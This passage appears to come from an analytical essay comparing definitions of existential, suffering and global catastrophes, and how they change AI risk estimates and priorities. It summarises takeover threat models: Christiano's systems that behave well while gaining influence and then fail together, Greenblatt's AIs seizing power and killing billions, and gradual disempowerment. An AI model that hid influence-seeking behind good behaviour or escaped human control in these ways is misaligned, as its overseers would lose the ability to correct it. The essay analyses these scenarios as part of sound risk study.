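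Suffering can also grow enormously without a rise in human deaths, so a suffering catastrophe need not look like a global one. DiGiovanni gives the precedent of factory farming, which developed alongside economic growth. It was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020 and may account for a large fraction of all the suffering in history, though it is far too small to be an s-risk.

In a footnote, Aird speculates that human extinction might also be a suffering catastrophe if there are vast numbers of suffering beings elsewhere in the universe and humanity could one day help them. The asteroid would then belong in all three circles. This fits the definitions awkwardly, because they refer to events that bring about suffering, and the asteroid would only remove a chance to end existing suffering.

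In the comments, a reader called Rocket asked why the last diagram lists "people decide to lock in vast nonhuman suffering" under failed continuation. Aird replied that he meant astronomical amounts of suffering in a world where humanity survives, and conceded that his wording was imprecise. Locking in such suffering would probably rule out anything close to the best possible future, which is essentially what he meant by the destruction of humanity's potential.

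That reply sets a lower bar than his earlier definition, because a future can fall well short of the best possible one without losing "the vast majority" of its value. The two tests give different results in Daniel's mixed universe.

### A universe one quarter suffering

Suppose that a wholly happy universe is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0. In the mixed universe, three quarters is filled with happiness and one quarter with suffering of equal intensity. If suffering weighs *w* times as much as happiness, the mixed universe is worth

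0.75 − 0.25*w*

and falls short of the wholly happy universe by 0.25 × (1 + *w*).

| Weight of suffering (*w*) | Value of the mixed universe | Share of the happy universe's value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 2.6 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | −0.50 | 150% |

At *w* = 1, half the value is lost. Half is not the vast majority, so the mixed universe is not an existential catastrophe under Aird's rewording of Ord, even though a quarter of it consists of suffering. It probably is one by the standard in his reply to Rocket, since a future worth half of the best possible is hardly close to the best. At *w* = 2, 75% of the value is lost, and the answer under the rewording depends on whether that counts as the vast majority. At *w* = 3, the suffering cancels out all the happiness, and the future is worth no more than an empty universe.

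These figures assume that humanity could have had the wholly happy universe. Now suppose that the mixed universe is humanity's full potential, because nobody could remove the suffering without losing the happiness that outweighs it. Humanity then loses no potential at any weight below 3. At *w* = 1, for example, the best achievable value and the value achieved are both 0.5. Above 3, the mixed universe can't be humanity's full potential, because an empty universe would be better. Daniel allows that some s-risks may not be existential because humanity's full potential might include suffering that is outweighed in this way.

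Aird's claim that some suffering catastrophes are not existential doesn't depend on this assumption. Under the "vast majority" wording, the case where *w* = 1 is enough to support the claim, even if the suffering was entirely avoidable. The assumption is also strange, since a civilisation able to fill the universe could presumably have happiness without so much suffering.

The claim depends on what counts as an s-risk. In the forum discussion *question about terminology for lesser x risks and s risks*, someone who has done research on reducing s-risks admits to having no perfectly clear definition of them, but generally uses the term for astronomical suffering, enough to make the value of the future negative. In the mixed universe, that means a weight above 3. Such a future has lost more than 100% of the happy universe's value, so it passes any threshold for an existential catastrophe. On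 this usage, s-risks would be a subset of existential risks, and the second mistake Aird describes would not be a mistake.

Aird also warns that his last diagram may be wrong under a sufficiently suffering-focused theory of ethics, because anything short of almost eliminating suffering might then count as an existential catastrophe. For example, if only 1% of the universe were suffering, its value would fall short of the happy universe by 0.01 × (1 + *w*), which reaches 90% at *w* = 89. Some theories give the worst suffering what DiGiovanni calls lexical priority, meaning that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, so no finite weight can represent them. In either case, the suffering circle would move almost entirely inside the existential one.

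Arepo concludes that people who discuss suffering catastrophes should state the ethical theory they are assuming, and that discussing specific scenarios, such as the systematic oppression of animals, is often more helpful. On a sufficiently negative ethic, Arepo notes, even a universe of happy people who occasionally feel a moment of melancholy for their ancestors would count as a suffering catastrophe. Under the older definition as Aird quotes it, however, that universe might qualify through sheer numbers, whatever ethic one holds. Arepo's advice matters more for the overlap with existential catastrophes, since the mixed universe counts as an existential catastrophe at *w* = 3 but not at *w* = 1.

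## What do the distinctions change in judging AI risk?

Aird's two posts use AI only for examples and don't estimate or rank AI risks. But the distinctions matter for estimating the danger from AI, because anyone who does so has to say which event the estimate is for. They also matter for deciding what to work on, because people often base their arguments about that on such estimates.

In 2023, Aird was co-leading research on AI governance at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In an interview that year on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI in the next hundred years at about 25%. He treated the figure as tentative and said he had based it mostly on deference to other people. He also thought it combined different possibilities, since things may already be on course to go well whatever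 anyone does, or disaster may already be close to certain, and nobody can yet tell which.

In the same interview Aird says "we all die", which he explains is shorthand for a wider set of outcomes. Elsewhere he describes the risk as a 25% chance that "everything's awful forever", which sounds more like a dystopia. He had complained about this kind of loose usage in 2020. He does warn his listeners, but anyone who missed the warning would take 25% for an estimate of extinction.

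He treats misalignment as the first problem, though he calls that order debatable. A misaligned system does not try to do what its operator wants. Solving misalignment would still leave misuse, because an obedient system would do terrible things if its operator asked. It would also leave what he calls structural risks. A world full of AI assistants might become so fast and complicated that people lose control of it, even if no system is misaligned and nobody intends harm. He does not think avoiding all these risks is enough. In his view, a good long-term future also requires something like Ord's Long Reflection, so humanity could survive AI without achieving such a future.

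### How the definition shapes the number

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields. The 11 "sceptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records on shorter-term questions. The institute chose both groups for their disagreement, so the results show how far apart the groups were but are weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

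The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, in which world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million for at least a million consecutive years. This definition sets numerical thresholds for Ord's unrecoverable collapse but leaves out unrecoverable dystopia, so a permanent world tyranny with eight billion subjects and a healthy economy would not count. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

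Josh Rosenberg, a co-author of the study, explained the choice in the comments. The team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but after several interviews with experts they could not find satisfactory criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia" or, especially, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their advisers who were concerned about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The compromise was reasonable, since forecasters can't usefully compare their answers if each has a different event in mind.

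For AI, however, the study's definition may leave out more of the existential risk than it includes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. He later estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. In his typical scenario, the economy grows enormously and the AIs in charge keep some humans alive. They might kill billions while seizing power and then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources. In a more peaceful version, AIs win legal rights, respect most property, and gradually earn nearly all the wealth and power. World GDP never falls below $1 trillion in either case. Someone who shared Greenblatt's view and put existential catastrophe from AI takeover at 20% would therefore answer the institute's question with about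 5%.

Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful version is, since everyone now alive could have a full and comfortable life, but he counts it as an existential catastrophe because the term concerns long-run potential. He also noticed that the concerned group seemed to expect more deaths than he did. The group's median estimate of the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the sceptics' was 1%. Such a disaster would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. The sceptics thought it about eight times as likely as the existential catastrophe the study asked about, though the question as Rosenberg reports it does not limit the deaths to those caused by AI.

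The two groups came much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. The set included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population through misalignment, and a fall in average self-rated well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The wider definition does not explain all of this agreement, because the period also changed and the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the millennium. The broader set still misses some existential catastrophes, such as a desired dystopia, whose inhabitants might rate their lives at 9 out of 10.

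In a more recent survey, in February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Disempowerment means humanity's loss of control over its future. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

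This wording covers Greenblatt's takeovers, but respondents interpreted it differently. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another excluded cases where humans deliberately empowered a successor species that kept many of our values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and the chance of disempowerment well above that, but added that the future might still have value if humanity were disempowered. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. The first two had in effect narrowed the question to something like Ord's definition, while the third was estimating the chance of a loss of control that might or might not be a catastrophe.

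| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aird, 2023 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | Next 100 years | 25% |
| Institute's study, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse | By 2100 | 20% concerned, 0.12% sceptics |
| Institute's study, 2023 | More than 60% of humans die within five years | Before 2100 | 32% concerned, 1% sceptics |
| Institute's study, 2023 | AI causes extinction, a halved population or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | 40% concerned, 30% sceptics |
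| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |

Aird, the concerned group and the Summit attendees all gave figures between 20% and 25%, but they were estimating different events, so the similar figures don't show that they agree. Greenblatt's 20% and 5% could both be true of the same expected future.

The Summit survey also asked whether people who work on existential risk should put more or less effort into each problem, on a scale from −2 to +2. Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, and the negative score came almost entirely from respondents who expected human-level AI later than 2032. The question was about additional effort, so a respondent could score misalignment lower while thinking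 it more dangerous, if they believed it already had more people working on it. One critic said that some respondents might have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one.

The same critic objected to the sample because the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, and had given them widely read memos that promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover. The critic thought this cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser conceded the point about shared beliefs, but replied that attendees had upvoted many of the memos themselves and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Even if the memos changed few minds, the scores don't reliably show the views of groups with few attendees.

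### Catastrophes without a takeover day

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the slow alignment failure that Aird thought would qualify as an existential catastrophe. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help someone live well. In Christiano's scenario, companies and governments pursue these measurable substitutes more effectively as AI grows more capable. People correct the worst results for a while, until the system is too complex for them to understand. They keep getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. When civilisation spreads to the stars, today's human values are only one weak influence among many.

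Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and he adds a second, more violent failure. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well while that brought them more influence, and stop behaving well once people could no longer recover from many systems failing together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. He also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders find that nobody carries out their orders.

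In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk concerns an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including misinformation, loss of privacy and economic disruption, which wear down society's resilience until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She takes Ord as representative of the decisive view because he describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, "the point where we failed".

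That reading conflates being decisive with being abrupt or noticeable. A moment can be decisive without being either, as Ord's own climate example shows. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path also has a decisive moment, when the final shock makes recovery impossible. She distinguishes catastrophes by how humanity reaches them, whereas Ord's tree classifies them by where humanity ends up, and these are independent questions. Her slow path ends in collapse, while Christiano's whimper ends in something closer to a dystopia, with a rich and expanding civilisation that mostly serves other goals. The Forecasting Research Institute's question could in principle cover Kasirzadeh's collapse but would not cover Christiano's outcome.

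Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer the fullest argument that a slow loss of control could be existential. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but that reason weakens if it can tax AI companies instead. Competition pushes each firm and state to replace people with AI, and the companies that gain can spend their wealth on influencing law and public opinion. All of this could happen without an AI plotting against anyone, so making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough to stop it.

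The paper describes two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans remain wealthy, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but the economy increasingly serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Ord, call this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction. Absolute disempowerment would clearly be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Whether relative disempowerment would be one depends on what the AI-run economy does with its resources. If it spends them on calculations of no value to anyone, most of humanity's potential is gone. If the AIs are worthy successors or look after human interests well, much of it may survive.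 The Summit respondents had disagreed on this point.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would run so smoothly, arguing that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and so picture a society moving towards disaster without serious opposition. People act on their interpretation of events, much as depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might therefore set off mass movements, political conflict or a sudden change of course. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any technological one.

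The charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer that pressure from the other systems could defeat them. Christiano also expects populist movements, but thinks that states which apply the brakes would fall behind economically and militarily. Still, neither work shows that resistance must fail, and Jedlička gives good reason to be less confident in any single slow path. But resistance might also lead to a large war, which would itself be a global catastrophe, and the violent failure Christiano describes is most likely to begin during such a conflict.

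### From definitions to priorities

A measure that reduces the risk of one kind of catastrophe may not reduce the risk of another. Suppose that engineers learn to make AI systems that always obey their operators. This would remove one route to extinction, but a dictator could use the same systems to stay in power for ever, and their owners might create vast numbers of suffering digital minds. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025) for an EA Forum debate, MichaelStJules gives improving the lives of future beings priority over preventing extinction. He doesn't think we should ensure that future beings exist for their own sake, so he sees preventing extinction as mainly helping the billions of people who would otherwise die. Far more beings, an astronomical number, could fare well or badly if humanity survives.

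Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, makes a more general case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. It presents this as a complement to preventing catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the underlying model: MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, approximates the expected value of the future as

S × F

where S is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best that is feasible. His illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F. Raising F by one percentage point then adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, while raising S by one point adds only 0.001. He prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in each problem. Removing 1% of the shortfall in F adds 0.0072, and removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe adds 0.0002, a ratio of 36 to 1.

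These results depend on how MacAskill defines an existential catastrophe. He counts an event as one only if it all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. Aird's definition is far less demanding, requiring only the loss of the "vast majority" of humanity's potential. A future worth 5% of the best feasible one has lost 95% of that potential, so it seems to count as an existential catastrophe in Aird's terms, but in MacAskill's model humanity has "survived". With F at 10%, the average surviving future is nearly as bad. Much of the problem that MacAskill contrasts with existential risk would therefore be existential risk under Aird's wording. Greaves's definition differs from both because it measures loss from the present expected value, here 0.08, so a future worth 0.10 would be a slight improvement.

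Read literally, the definition counts a future dominated by torment as survival, because its value is far below zero rather than close to it. Preventing such a future would be work on what MacAskill calls Flourishing (F). He assumes that F is positive overall, which makes survival worth having. If someone expects enough suffering to make F negative, then on their view raising S would make things worse.

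Preventing AI takeover could also count as work on Flourishing rather than survival, depending on how the terms are defined. One participant in the 2025 debate classed almost all existential risk from AI as a question about the value of surviving futures, arguing that AIs would carry on Earth-originating intelligence even if every human died. MacAskill notes that something similar could happen in his own model. If a worthless AI civilisation displaced aliens who would have used the same resources well, its effect would be very negative rather than near zero, and stopping it would count as work on Flourishing. He chooses not to win the argument this way, and adjusts his baseline so that preventing AI takeover still counts as work on survival. He is right to do so, because reclassifying a project doesn't change its value.

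MacAskill has another argument that does not depend on labels. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody's work turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, the chance that the world is badly run rises to 95%, and the expected value of F drops from 10% to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of what it had seemed. But MacAskill also gives a reason why higher risk might go with a higher F. If computers can in principle do far more with the same number of operations, AI takeover may be more likely, and a future that escapes it may be able to produce more value.

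Neither argument shows that anyone knows how to raise F. MacAskill says that if the case for such work fails, it probably fails on tractability. Rules on the rights of AIs or the ownership of space need wide agreement, and some people would oppose them out of self-interest, whereas a single company can pay for alignment research. Results may also come too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years. He replies that risks from AI takeover seemed just as intractable a decade ago, and that the field has many parts, which are unlikely to all be hopeless. One of his examples is preventing military coups carried out with AI, which very few people work on, though many worry about autocracy.

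Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, is more pessimistic. He argues that researchers know the most plausible sources of existential risk and have at least some ways to reduce them. But he thinks the futures in which humanity survives are too varied and complex for anyone to steer over centuries, and that most attempts might do good in some of them and harm in others. Derek Shiller replied that AI may make long-term influence easier by allowing people to design institutions that stick to their goals. Maxime Riché objected that AI alignment and governance work can both reduce existential risk and improve the futures that follow, so the two aims can't differ greatly in tractability where they depend on the same work. Davidmanheim answered that Riché had introduced a division that wasn't in the original post. Davidmanheim would class alignment as preventing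 existential risk.

Riché's point holds for alignment research but not for projects such as rights for digital minds, which do little to prevent extinction. For those projects, MacAskill's ratio gives a rough test. If S is 80% and F is 10%, work on Flourishing is the better choice when the share of its problem that it removes is more than one thirty-sixth of the share of existential risk that the same effort would remove. That is a low bar for work that reliably helps. But if Davidmanheim is right that nobody can tell whether the work helps or harms, its expected effect may be close to zero, even when multiplied by 36.
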